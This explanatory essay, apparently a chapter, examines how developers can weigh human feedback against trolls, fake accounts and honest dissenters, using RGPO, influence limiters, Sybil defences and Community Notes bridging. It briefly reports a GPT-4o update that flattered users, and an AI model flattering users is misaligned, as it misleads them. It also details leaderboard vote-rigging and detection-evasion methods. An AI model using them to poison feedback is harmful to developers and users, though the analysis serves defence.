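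In another test on a small model, they added artificial noise to one of two annotators' labels, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. They didn't include anyone who lied on purpose. They also prove that the estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities are already correct, but warn that a badly misaligned starting model could make wrong labels look right.

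### Estimating trust before training

The July 2026 paper *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* keeps the two tasks more separate. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first runs Dawid and Skene's procedure on comparisons that several people have judged. The true verdict can be A, B or a tie, and an annotator's reliability score is their chance of reporting it correctly, averaged over the three possible verdicts. RGPO then drops the comparisons it estimates to be ties and trains on the most probable verdict for each of the rest.

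It also gives each comparison a weight according to how far reliable annotators agree. Suppose annotators with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 pick A and one with 0.3 picks B. A then has 2.2 of the 2.5 units of reliability, or 88%. RGPO converts this share into an agreement score s, which is one minus the entropy of the split. A unanimous vote gives s = 1, an even split gives 0, and this vote gives 0.47. With the default setting, the training weight is

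[tanh(s) + 1] / 2,

or 0.72 here. By this formula a unanimous comparison gets 0.88 and an evenly split one 0.5, so even complete disagreement reduces a comparison's influence by less than half.

The experiments added RGPO to DPO and two similar methods, SimPO and IPO, for two base models. The baselines counted every annotator's vote equally. On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. The largest gain on that dataset and measure was for Qwen2.5-7B with SimPO, from 73.1% to 80.1%. A few results on other measures were slightly worse than the baseline. For example, the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

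Most of the improvement came from the estimated verdicts. Without them, Llama-3-8B with DPO had a win rate of 35.8%, almost the same as the baseline, while without the agreement weights it had 37.5%. But the estimation also left fewer comparisons to train on, because it classed 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. Some of the gain may come from dropping closely split comparisons, which a developer could do without knowing who voted. The paper compares RGPO with a filter based on annotators' stated confidence, but that filter removed only 4% of the individual judgements. A fairer test would drop the same number of comparisons as RGPO, choosing the most closely split.

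The second dataset, HelpSteer2, provides even weaker evidence about trust in people. It has no annotator codes, so the experiments used each judgement's position in the list as a stand-in for the person who made it. The six positions differ in their scoring patterns, according to the paper, but it is unknown whether each one corresponds to a consistent group of people.

MultiPref has an average of about 184 judgements per annotator, far more than most chatbot users would leave, but some annotators contributed very few. Those annotators accounted for most of the reliability scores below 0.4. A developer who banned everyone with a low score would therefore mainly ban people she knew little about. She could avoid this by starting everyone at the crowd's average and moving each score away from it only as evidence accumulates.

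The annotators in both datasets disagreed, made mistakes and sometimes guessed, but nobody had asked them to mislead the model. Like the RE-PO results, these results are evidence about ordinary inconsistency and don't show how well either method would resist a deliberate attack.

### Discard, down-weight or invert

When a source has a poor trust score, a developer can discard its feedback, give it less weight or reverse it. Each choice carries a risk in the example of the twenty users, where ten helpers supply 100 true labels and ten trolls supply 100 labels, of which 20 are true.

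| What the developer does | Labels left | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 200 | 120 |
| Discards the ten trolls | 100 | 100 |
| Discards the ten trolls and, by mistake, two helpers | 80 | 80 |
| Inverts the ten trolls | 200 | 180 |
| Inverts the ten trolls and, by mistake, two helpers | 200 | 160 |
| Inverts the ten helpers instead of the trolls | 200 | 20 |

Discarding a source is safe when the developer has plenty of other feedback on the same subjects. She may lose good labels by mistake, but she doesn't create false ones. If the source was only guessing, she loses nothing. Discarding becomes dangerous when the discarded sources supply most of the true labels on some subject, as the helpers who reported abuse did in the gaslight case.

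Down-weighting a user's labels makes sense when she is unsure whether to trust the user. Suppose she is 70% sure that a user is a troll who lies four times in five, and believes that if not, the user is right 90% of the time. Each of the user's labels is then true with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 41%. The earlier weight formula, ln(p/(1 − p)), gives a weight of −0.4, compared with −1.4 if she were certain the user was a troll. If she were 57% sure, the weight would be zero. As long as she estimates her uncertainty honestly, the formula already gives doubtful users small weights, so she doesn't need a separate rule for them.

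A small weight doesn't limit the total influence of a source that sends a lot of feedback. A thousand labels with a weight of 0.05 have as much influence as fifty labels at full weight, so each account's total influence still needs a cap. Down-weighting also leaves a troll with some influence, which matters on a subject where few other people have voted.

Inverting a source's answers recovers the most information, but only when the source is wrong far more often than chance. It works for choices between two answers, because with three or more, knowing that a label is false doesn't reveal the right one. The source must also be wrong consistently across subjects, since inverting the answers of someone who lies about one subject would falsify their honest answers on the others. The developer also has to know which side is telling the truth. TriTrust's results with three adversaries show what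 happens when the majority is dishonest, and the last row of the table shows the resulting harm.

Even with verified answers, a short record is weak evidence for inverting a user's labels. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users are trolls who are wrong 80% of the time, and the rest are honest but right only 60% of the time because the subject is difficult. The developer verifies ten labels from each user and inverts the labels of everyone who got two or fewer right. On average, she will invert the labels of about seven trolls and twelve honest users. An honest minority with opposite tastes may also get negative trust, and inverting its votes would train the model against its preferences.

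Because of these risks, she could start by setting every negative trust score to zero, then invert a source's labels only when verified answers confirm its long record. She would lose little by doing this in the twenty-user case. By the earlier rule for random flips, labels with a 20% error rate are worth (1 − 0.4)² = 36% as much as clean ones, so inverting the trolls' 100 labels would add about as much as 36 more labels from a helper.

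## Users who hide, adapt or open many accounts

A trust score works only if a source's past answers predict its future ones. A troll can prevent this by lying rarely, by answering honestly until the developer trusts him, or by opening new accounts when the old ones have bad records.

### Lying rarely

Suppose the developer can check ratings against a perfect reference and rejects every user who disagrees with it more than 10% of the time. A troll who lies in exactly 10% of his ratings passes, however long she watches him. If his attack needs 250 false ratings, slightly more than the 200 in Hilel and colleagues' main experiments, he has to submit 2,500 in total. The 2,250 true ratings take him time, but they do little to offset the false ones if they concern other subjects.

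The reference she actually has is the earlier classifier, which conflicts with even a helper's ratings a fifth of the time. If she raises the limit to 30% so that most helpers pass, a troll can lie in almost a sixth of his ratings and needs to submit only about 1,500. A troll who lies in a tenth of his ratings conflicts with the classifier 26% of the time, compared with 20% for a helper. She could try to measure conflict rates precisely enough to classify both correctly 95% of the time, but she would need about 530 ratings from each user.

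A different approach is to cap how many ratings count per account, which doesn't require spotting any lies.

| Limit | What 250 false ratings require |
|---|---|
| None | 1 account, 250 ratings |
| At most 5 counted ratings per account | 50 accounts, 250 ratings |
| At most 10% disagreement with a perfect reference | 1 account, 2,500 ratings |
| At most 50 counted ratings and 10% disagreement | 50 accounts, 2,500 ratings |

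The cap discards many good ratings when a few honest people supply most of the data. If 900 users leave two ratings each and 100 users leave a hundred each, a cap of five keeps 2,300 of the 11,800 ratings. All the lost ratings come from the users whose reliability she can judge best. She can still use their full records to estimate trust, and count only five ratings from each user in training. A cap of five per subject would discard fewer honest ratings. Someone who rates answers about cooking, tax and football would lose little, while a troll pushing one false claim would still need 50 accounts.

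A disagreement limit also penalizes heavy users the most. If honest people disagree with the reference 12% of the time, perhaps because they ask harder questions, about a third of those with ten ratings will exceed a 10% limit by chance, compared with 97% of those with a thousand ratings.

### Earning trust and spending it

A troll can also behave well for months and then suddenly start lying. Suppose 90% of his first 200 ratings are right, and he then inverts his next 50. His lifetime accuracy falls only to 74%, so the earlier weight formula still gives him a weight of 1.0, and his false votes push the result toward the wrong answer.

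The developer could check only each user's latest 20 ratings. About two of the troll's would be right, so a pass mark of 14 would stop him. But shorter records are noisier. An honest user who is right 90% of the time and leaves 500 ratings goes through 25 such checks and has about a 6% chance of failing at least one. The check also comes too late if the developer has already trained on the false ratings. She can hold ratings back until she has checked the whole batch, though this is awkward for a company that updates its model every few hours.

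People can also use a good record that someone else earned. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) mentions a side market around Digg, a site where users voted on articles, in which people paid to have articles rated highly.

### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami's answer, which they first published in 2007, is to make users pay for their influence with useful ratings. They designed the *influence limiter* for systems that recommend books or films, where each rating changes a prediction of what somebody else will like. Applied to the developer's abuse classifier, it would work like this:

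1. Give each new account a small allowance.
2. When a user rates a message, let the rating move the current prediction only as far as the allowance permits.
3. When the true answer arrives, measure whether that move made the prediction better or worse.
4. Add any improvement to the allowance and subtract any harm.

The starting allowance is c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the developer wants to withstand and c is the total damage she will accept. With n = 1,000 and c = 10, it is 0.01. Suppose the classifier gives a message a 50% chance of being unsafe, and a new user's rating would move this to 90%. In a simple version of the limiter, an allowance of 0.01 moves the prediction 1% of the way, to 50.4%. If the message is unsafe, the squared error falls from 0.250 to 0.246 and the allowance grows to 0.014. If it is safe, the error rises to 0.254 and the allowance shrinks to 0.006.

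Each account can do at most 0.01 more harm than the good it has already done, so a thousand accounts can do at most 10 in net harm. This bound holds regardless of how many raters are honest. The earlier trick of copying the classifier's prediction to earn trust also fails, because a rating that doesn't change the prediction earns no trust.

This protection also limits the influence of honest newcomers. In the example, each helpful rating raises a small allowance by about 40%, so an honest user needs 15 helpful ratings to reach full influence. That number rises to about 29 if the developer wants to withstand 100,000 fake accounts instead of 1,000. Resnick and Sami proved that the information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that any system with the same protection must discard about that much in the worst case. An informed rater and a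 random guesser look alike at first, so a system that restrains guessers must restrain both, and if the number of fake accounts has no limit, the system has to ignore everyone.

The twenty users with ten labels each would never get past the early stage. The limiter also needs the true answers afterwards. A recommender gets them when the customer rates the film, but the chatbot developer would have to verify them herself. In a neural network, one rating can also change thousands of predictions, so its effect is harder to measure than in a system that predicts one customer's rating of one film.

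A more basic gap is that Resnick and Sami limit net damage over all items, not damage to any particular one, which leaves room for targeted attacks. A harasser could build up a large allowance by rating ordinary messages, then use it on ratings of insults aimed at one journalist. Separate allowances for each subject would prevent that, but honest users would then start with almost no allowance on every new subject. Resnick and Sami also acknowledge that the limiter counts only the immediate effect of a rating, so an attacker might still gain by misleading later predictions.

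### Why fake accounts are hard to rule out

The limiter's guarantee depends on n, and the developer can't simply count fake accounts. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proved that fake identities are hard to keep out when nobody is in charge of identities. He considered computers that know one another only through messages on a shared network. Each honest computer presents one identity, and a dishonest one presents as many as it can.

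Without an authority to verify identities, two identities can show that they are separate only by doing something one computer could not, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ten participants. If the tests don't all happen at once, he can pass as any number, because he can reuse the same machine for each test.

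Vouching doesn't help much. If the network accepts any newcomer that three accepted members vouch for, then three colluding members, or one attacker with enough resources to get three identities accepted, can admit as many fakes as they like. To prevent this, members would need nearly equal resources, the network would have to run its tests simultaneously across the whole system, and each newcomer would need more members to vouch for it than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems.

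A chatbot company is in a better position because it is an authority that decides who gets an account. But it rarely meets its users, so it relies on email providers, phone companies or others to tell them apart, and its protection is only as good as theirs. If a usable phone number costs a troll $2, the 50 accounts in the earlier example cost him $100. A puzzle at sign-up has the same weakness as other tests that users don't all take at the same time, since one person can solve 50 in a row.

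According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks is trusted certification, in which an authority gives each participant exactly one identity. In practice, someone has to check people by hand or in person, and the authority has to detect lost and stolen identities. That is a lot to ask of honest users just to let them click a thumbs-up button, and it would link their ratings to their legal names.

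### Passing trust along a network

Another way to deal with fakes is to let people create them but make them worthless. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts from a few accounts that the operator knows to be good:

1. Each account divides its trust among the accounts it has had good dealings with.
2. The operator puts all the initial trust in the known good accounts.
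3. In each round, every account passes its trust on in those proportions, while a fixed share of all trust, say 20%, returns to the known good accounts.
4. The rounds continue until the amounts settle.

Suppose a troll runs a group of fake accounts that trust only one another, and one careless honest user gives 5% of their trust to the group. The accounts pass this trust among themselves, but the group loses 20% of it each round. The group's total trust settles where the inflow equals the loss, at a fifth of the honest user's trust, whether the troll has fifty accounts or fifty thousand. To gain more, the troll has to win over more honest users.

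SybilGuard, which Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues published in 2006, uses links between people who know each other. A troll can create any number of accounts and link them together, but he needs real people to accept links to them. Each account sends a long random path through the network, and an honest account accepts another if their paths cross. Honest people's paths nearly always cross because their part of the network is well connected. A fake account's path can reach that part only through one of the troll's few links to honest people. With n honest accounts, each such link lets in at most on the order of √n log n fakes. This is consistent with Douceur because SybilGuard adds the assumption that friendships are hard to fake.

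*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The worst-case loss to each honest user doesn't depend on the number of users, and this guarantee holds simultaneously for several honest groups with incompatible tastes.

These methods suit networks whose members deal with one another, but most chatbot users have no links to other users. The developer could treat invitations or agreement between users' ratings as links, but a troll can produce agreement by copying popular opinions.

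### Vote rigging on chatbot leaderboards

Researchers have studied these attacks in most detail on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Like a developer training a model on human feedback, the site must decide which voters to believe, even though it isn't training a model itself.

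Model names stay hidden until the visitor has voted, so an attacker first has to recognise which model wrote an answer. Huang and colleagues (2025) could do this with about 95% accuracy for most models they tested in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) found that image generators also have recognisable signatures. Huang and colleagues also used about 1.7 million past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model appears.

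| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to submit far more prompts than votes because the site picks the models and rarely shows him the target. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that he can also use contests between other models. Bradley–Terry scores are linked across all the models, so these votes can change the target's rank too. With 20,000 rigged votes, this method raised a model by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the target's own contests. Some models rose after only a few hundred votes. *InterPol* (2026) similarly found that moving one model from fifth place to first took 22,200 interactions when the attacker voted against higher-ranked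 rivals as well as for the target, and 45,800 when he voted only for the target.

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per action) + (cost of learning to recognise the target),

where N is the number of actions, m is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Without any limits, they put the total at about $440. If the site allowed 20 prompts per account, the 206,000 prompts in the table would take 10,300 accounts. They suggest basing m on honest users' activity, for instance the median. That choice would restrict the more active half of honest users.

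They also suggest ignoring or discounting votes on prompts that someone has used before, and estimate that this would cost the attacker about $2.20 per prompt, or about $450,000 for the largest attack in the table. That estimate looks too high, because they assume the attacker must learn to recognise the target again for every new prompt. Min and colleagues' classifier identified the correct model out of 25 almost 80% of the time on prompts it had not seen.

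### How well the site can spot a rigger

To find dishonest voters, Huang and colleagues calculate how probable a user's choices would be for an ordinary user. They reject users whose choices are less probable than those of 99% of simulated ordinary users, so they wrongly reject about 1% of honest users. The test catches an attacker who votes at random in contests that don't include the target, but misses one who follows the public ranking in those contests. The site could publish a slightly altered ranking and look for users who copy its errors, but larger alterations would make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

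Min and colleagues used the same test against their own attacks. It detected one of them well, but mixing in about 20% ordinary votes cut the detection rate to 20% while reducing the attack's gain in rank by less than 15%. A second version, which needs only the published scores, was hard to detect even without added ordinary votes. Temporarily ignoring users who repeat the same passive vote worked better, removing 80% of the gain, but an attacker can avoid this by varying those votes.

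The site already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users before its work with Huang and colleagues, and it was adding logins and another bot check when they published. Its operators told them they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Bot checks alone are weak evidence of safety. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that a program got past two of them on the live site in October 2024 and submitted a vote. LMArena (2025) says in its leaderboard policy that it publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that anyone can audit the results. An attacker can use the same material to learn how ordinary voters behave.

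Nearly all these figures come from replaying old votes, and the site has grown since. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports over five million votes on the main text leaderboard and roughly 100,000 on the smaller boards for code and search. It predicts that manipulating the main leaderboard would take more votes than manipulating the smaller ones. It also discusses attackers who influence which models or languages the site compares. These attackers may not need to cast false votes, so a trust score based on false votes could miss them.

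Close rankings are fragile even without an attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looks for the fewest votes whose removal would change the leader. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough on one dataset. An attacker can't delete other people's votes, so this result is better evidence that the top models were nearly tied than that the ranking is easy to rig.

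### Checking the rating as well as the account

If a troll spreads lies across fifty new accounts, the developer can still examine the accounts' ratings. Accounts pushing the same claim may send near-identical prompts, and their ratings may contradict verified answers or the predictions of a model trained on trusted users' feedback.

Min and colleagues tested a filter of this kind against attackers with many accounts. It discards a vote if past results gave the losing model more than a certain chance of winning. With the strictest setting, 70%, the better attacks still gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the loosest setting. That setting also discards honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter deletes every vote for the weaker one, so the remaining votes exaggerate the difference and can never show that the weaker model has improved.

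User-level and example-level filters work better together because each makes the other harder to evade. Suppose an example-level filter flags 60% of false ratings and 5% of true ones, with each flag independent of the others, and the developer counts five ratings per account. She deletes every flagged rating. She can also reject any account with two or more flags, though this wrongly rejects about 2% of honest accounts.

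| Defence | Accounts needed to get 250 false ratings through |
|---|---|
| Cap of five ratings | 50 |
| Cap, and deletion of flagged ratings | 125 |
| Cap, deletion, and rejection of accounts with two or more flags | About 340 |

The last figure assumes that the troll adapts. If he lied in all five ratings, she would reject 91% of his accounts and he would need about 700. He does best by lying in two and answering honestly in three. A combination like the one Ju and colleagues tested can therefore help even with records this short, because a few flags on five ratings are weak evidence about a person but can still force an attacker to open several times as many accounts.

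The calculation fails on a subject that no honest user has rated, because the filter has nothing to compare the troll's ratings with. Fifty accounts are then enough again. The developer could keep ratings on new subjects out of training until some accounts with long records have rated those subjects too, but that would also delay the ratings of honest users who are the first to report a real problem.

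## Telling hostile users from honest dissenters

The filters described so far all treat disagreement as evidence against a user. But people also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 100 users choose between a gentle and a blunt answer to the same questions. Ninety mostly choose the gentle answer, and ten mostly choose the blunt one. The ten may sincerely like blunt answers, or they may be trolls who share the majority's taste and report the opposite.

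Votes alone can't distinguish a hostile user from an honest dissenter. In the signed-trust formula, a troll who reverses his preferences has α = −1 and picks the gentle answer with probability σ(−ΔR). A sincere user whose rewards are the exact opposite of the majority's has a reward difference of −ΔR, so he picks it with the same probability. Longer voting records don't help, because the two users have the same probabilities on every comparison.

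| Comparison | Votes for gentle, the other 90 | Votes for gentle, the ten | Gentle's share, all counted | Ten discarded | Ten inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 63 | 3 | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 54 | 4 | 58% | 60% | 60% |

If the ten are trolls, the last two columns correctly show what all 100 people want. If they are sincere, the "all counted" column is correct. In that case, discarding their votes ignores their real preferences, and inverting their votes turns nine votes for the blunt answer in the first comparison into nine votes against it.

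The damage is greatest on subjects that mainly concern the minority. Suppose nine of the ten vote for the blunt answer, and only five other people vote, four of them for the gentle one. The blunt answer wins ten votes to five. If the developer inverts the ten's votes, it loses thirteen to two.

Many of the methods described earlier assume that this problem doesn't arise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* assumes that each comparison has one hidden true preference. It calls this preference a statistical summary, not the objectively correct answer, but an annotator with unusual tastes would still get a low reliability score. Qiao and Valiant's η allows for honest differences only by adding them to the error.

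### How far honest people differ

Honest groups can differ widely in their political judgements. Birdwatch, which Twitter later renamed Community Notes, lets volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) surveyed Twitter users outside the programme. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes selected by Birdwatch's algorithm helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. A filter that treated "helpful" as the correct answer would have marked about half the Republicans wrong, and about a fifth of the Democrats. Few of them can have been trolls, since they were answering a survey and not voting on which notes to publish.

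Few studies have directly measured whom reliability filters exclude. On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues found a reliable majority and a sizeable tail of annotators to whom their method gave less weight. The tail persisted with different starting values and base models, but careless annotators and annotators with minority tastes would both end up in it. A developer could learn more by comparing trust scores between groups in PRISM, whose participants also described their backgrounds.

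### Evidence from outside the votes

Questions with checkable answers can expose someone who reverses everything. Suppose the developer mixes in five such questions. A user who is right 90% of the time has a 99% chance of getting at least three right, whatever their taste in tone. A troll who knows just as much but reverses every answer has only a 1% chance. But a troll who lies only about matters of taste will pass as easily as the honest user.

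The developer can also compare a user's dissent across subjects. Someone who likes blunt answers should still agree with the majority about arithmetic and spelling, so a user who also disagrees about those is probably a troll. A user who disagrees only on answers about one politician is harder to judge, because a sincere supporter and a paid one would give the same ratings.

Users' stated reasons help when the developer can check them. If a user objects that a cited source doesn't support a claim, the developer can read the source, and the user's motives no longer matter. She can't check a preference such as "I prefer shorter answers", which a troll can write as easily as anyone else.

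Fifty accounts that rate the same answer within a minute are probably acting together, but honest people organise too. A patients' group, for example, might ask its members to vote down dangerous medical advice. The developer can give coordinated votes less weight than the same number of independent votes without deciding that the voters are lying.

A careful troll can pass all four checks by copying a real minority's opinions, giving plausible reasons and voting at an ordinary pace. The developer then has to decide how much influence such votes should have, regardless of who cast them.

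### Modelling more than one group

One option is to stop looking for a single right answer. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, look for groups of users with different goals in feedback on simulated robots. They start from a table showing how users' votes vary together and take its leading eigenvector, as in the spectral methods described earlier. This gives each user i a weight vᵢ. If fᵢ is +1 when the user picks A and −1 when they pick B, the crowd's verdict is the sign of

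Σ vᵢfᵢ.

The inventors of this formula also used the weights to detect a *cartel*, a small group that tries to steer the crowd away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues redefine a cartel as a minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's. The calculation is the same under both definitions, so it can detect a group but not its motive.

In one test, eleven simulated users wanted a hopping robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the robot tended to do one at the expense of the other, and the weights separated the two groups. After 100,000 steps, it could do both. Both groups then liked the same clips, so the weights could no longer separate them. A developer may therefore miss a minority if she never asks a question that the minority would answer differently.

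Chhan and colleagues simulated 110 users in one group and 40 in another. An automatic procedure first found the number of groups and sorted the users fairly reliably. The researchers then estimated each group's verdicts separately, and these were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority. However, every simulated user judged every comparison, which chatbot users don't do.

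A developer who finds two groups of users can train a reward model for each and offer both a gentle and a blunt chatbot. A group made up only of trolls would then spoil only its own version. But trolls can easily take over a small group. If ten trolls among 1,000 users join a minority of ten honest users, they make up half of that group despite being only 1% of all users.

### The bridging method of Community Notes

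Separate models don't help when everyone has to get the same result, such as whether a note appears under a post. Community Notes uses a *bridging* method, which favours notes that people with opposing views both find helpful. It codes ratings as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicts user u's rating of note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient the user is. The user's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint and leniency is iₙ. The 2022 version of the system published a note if iₙ was at least 0.40.

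Suppose 80% of raters have a viewpoint of +1, the other 20% have −1, and all are equally lenient. With μ at 0.17, the value that the algorithm estimated from X's data in 2025, and ignoring the penalties used in fitting, two notes might score as follows:

| Note | Found helpful by the larger side | Found helpful by the smaller side | Found helpful overall | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.36 |
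| Broadly liked | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.53 |

The partisan note has more support but stays hidden. The real system penalises large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness.

Wojcik and colleagues compared this method with an older rule that published notes if at least 84% of raters found them helpful. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw notes selected by the older rule were 22% less likely to agree with the misleading post, and people who saw notes selected by bridging were 41% less likely. Republicans rated the bridging notes about ten points more helpful than notes from simpler methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful. The team had used this survey to choose its algorithm, which may have inflated the result. In a later survey,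 the reduction in agreement was about 26%.

Bridging is slow because a note needs ratings from both sides before it can appear. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that X published 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours.

### The rater filter

Community Notes also gives each user a trust score. After a first round of fitting, the 2022 system gave notes provisional labels and calculated each user's *rater helpfulness*, the share of their ratings that matched those labels. It counted only a note's first five ratings, and only if they came within 48 hours of the note's creation. Other people's ratings weren't public yet, so users couldn't earn trust by copying them. The system then dropped everyone below 66% and fitted the model again.

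This filter, together with a rule about the quality of users' own notes, removed roughly half of all raters. Some were probably careless, but the filter would also remove a sincere user who often disagreed with the final labels. It could easily remove good raters by chance too. Someone with only two ratings that counted had to match the label both times, and a user who is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of failing.

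A score of this kind can also change how people vote. In September 2022 the programme began to score contributors on whether their ratings agreed with the final verdict, and made the right to write notes depend on the score. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 users who were active before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority users' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other users.

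These results are consistent with minority users hiding their opinions to protect their scores, but they don't prove it. The programme was also recruiting new raters, and it relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. However, Alimohammadi and colleagues found that existing users' viewpoints shifted more than newcomers' did. If users were conforming, they were protecting their scores by withholding the information the system needed, much as a troll can gain a higher trust score by copying the developer's classifier.

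Alimohammadi and colleagues propose rewarding consistency instead. They fit the bridging model, measure how far each user's ratings typically fall from its predictions, and give more weight to users with small deviations. Someone who predictably disagrees with the majority keeps their influence. In tests on later ratings, this weighting lowered the median prediction error by 28% and the mean error by 6%.

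Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that a consistent rater isn't necessarily reliable. A partisan who approves every note from his own side and rejects all others is perfectly predictable, but his ratings contain no information about quality. They replace iₙ in the formula with ρᵤiₙ, where ρᵤ measures how closely a user's ratings follow the quality of notes after accounting for viewpoint. The partisan's ρᵤ is close to zero, so his ratings hardly affect the result.

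On 45 million ratings from before the 2024 US election, this method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Nobody knows the true quality of these notes, so accuracy here means closeness to the estimate from a large number of ratings. The method still relies on consensus, so a user with good but unusual judgement would get a low ρᵤ if their disagreements didn't follow the model's single axis of viewpoints.

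### How trolls can use a veto

Bridging protects minorities by letting them block notes that only the majority likes, but trolls can use the same power if they pass for the other side. Suppose the smaller side in the example consists entirely of trolls. A note that 95% of honest raters and 5% of trolls mark as helpful then has an iₙ of 0.33 and stays hidden. The rater filter is meant to prevent this, but it can only remove trolls whose ratings conflict with the provisional labels. If the trolls have already kept the note from being labelled helpful, their ratings of it don't conflict with its label.

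X publishes its algorithm and the ratings, which let Truong and colleagues test such attacks on simulated raters. When about 12% of raters reversed their ratings of every note that deserved publication, the system published none of those notes. The filter worked well while bad raters made up less than about 10% of the crowd, but beyond 12% they shifted the consensus and no longer looked unreliable. Raters who targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of the crowd to suppress all of them, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to viewpoint, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nine in ten targeted notes.

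The simulated attackers had an advantage over real ones because they knew which notes deserved publication. Even without attackers, the system left roughly 40% of helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, it missed only 1.3%, which suggests that sparse ratings caused many of these misses.

New accounts are a particular weakness. Goyal and colleagues explain that the model places a new rater's viewpoint near zero until it has enough ratings to estimate that viewpoint. The new rater therefore looks neutral, and neutral raters have the most effect on a note's score. Meta's *Community Notes*, which also requires agreement between people who have disagreed before, admits only accounts that are more than six months old and have a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. This makes new fake accounts less useful, though an attacker can prepare accounts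 in advance.

### Trusting sincere users too far

A developer can also go wrong by trusting honest users about the wrong thing. For example, OpenAI used people's ratings as a reward signal for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and the updated model flattered users. Offline evaluations had looked good, and the few users who tried the model had seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

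A trust score based on agreement could have made this worse. If most users liked the flattery, the score would have given less weight to those who objected, as in the earlier case of users who approve of correct refusals.

A sincere rating is good evidence that the user liked an answer. It is weaker evidence that the answer was true or good for them, because most people like to be told that their plan is excellent. The developer can use ratings to choose between tones, for instance, but rely on fact-checking or expert review for medical advice. She can also limit how far user approval outweighs those signals in training.

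### Whether to keep long-term records

Honest dissenters benefit from long records. A developer who judges each label separately will see a minority's votes as a series of likely errors, but with a long record the developer can see that a user answers checkable questions correctly and differs only on matters of taste. Records also make it harder for a troll to start over with a new account, if the developer gives new accounts little influence.

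One objection is privacy. Community Notes calculates each user's fᵤ without asking them, and the result is close to an estimate of their political leaning. Goyal and colleagues caution that its positive and negative ends don't correspond to named political camps, but anyone who knows the politics of a few users could probably work out which end is which. A chatbot company's records could be more revealing, because people ask chatbots about their health, work and relationships.

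Long records can also be unfair. A user may have rated carelessly for a month and then improved, or changed their mind about what makes a good answer. If those old ratings count toward the user's score for years, the system keeps penalizing the user for them.

A developer can reduce these drawbacks by storing ratings under a pseudonym, letting old ones expire, and using the score only to weight feedback, never to decide what service a person gets. She could also let users see and contest their scores, though this would show a troll which of his lies she had noticed. Checking whether the filter excludes one group more than another is harder to reconcile with privacy, because she needs to know which users belong to which group. She could ask a sample of volunteers, but they may not be typical of the people the filter excludes.
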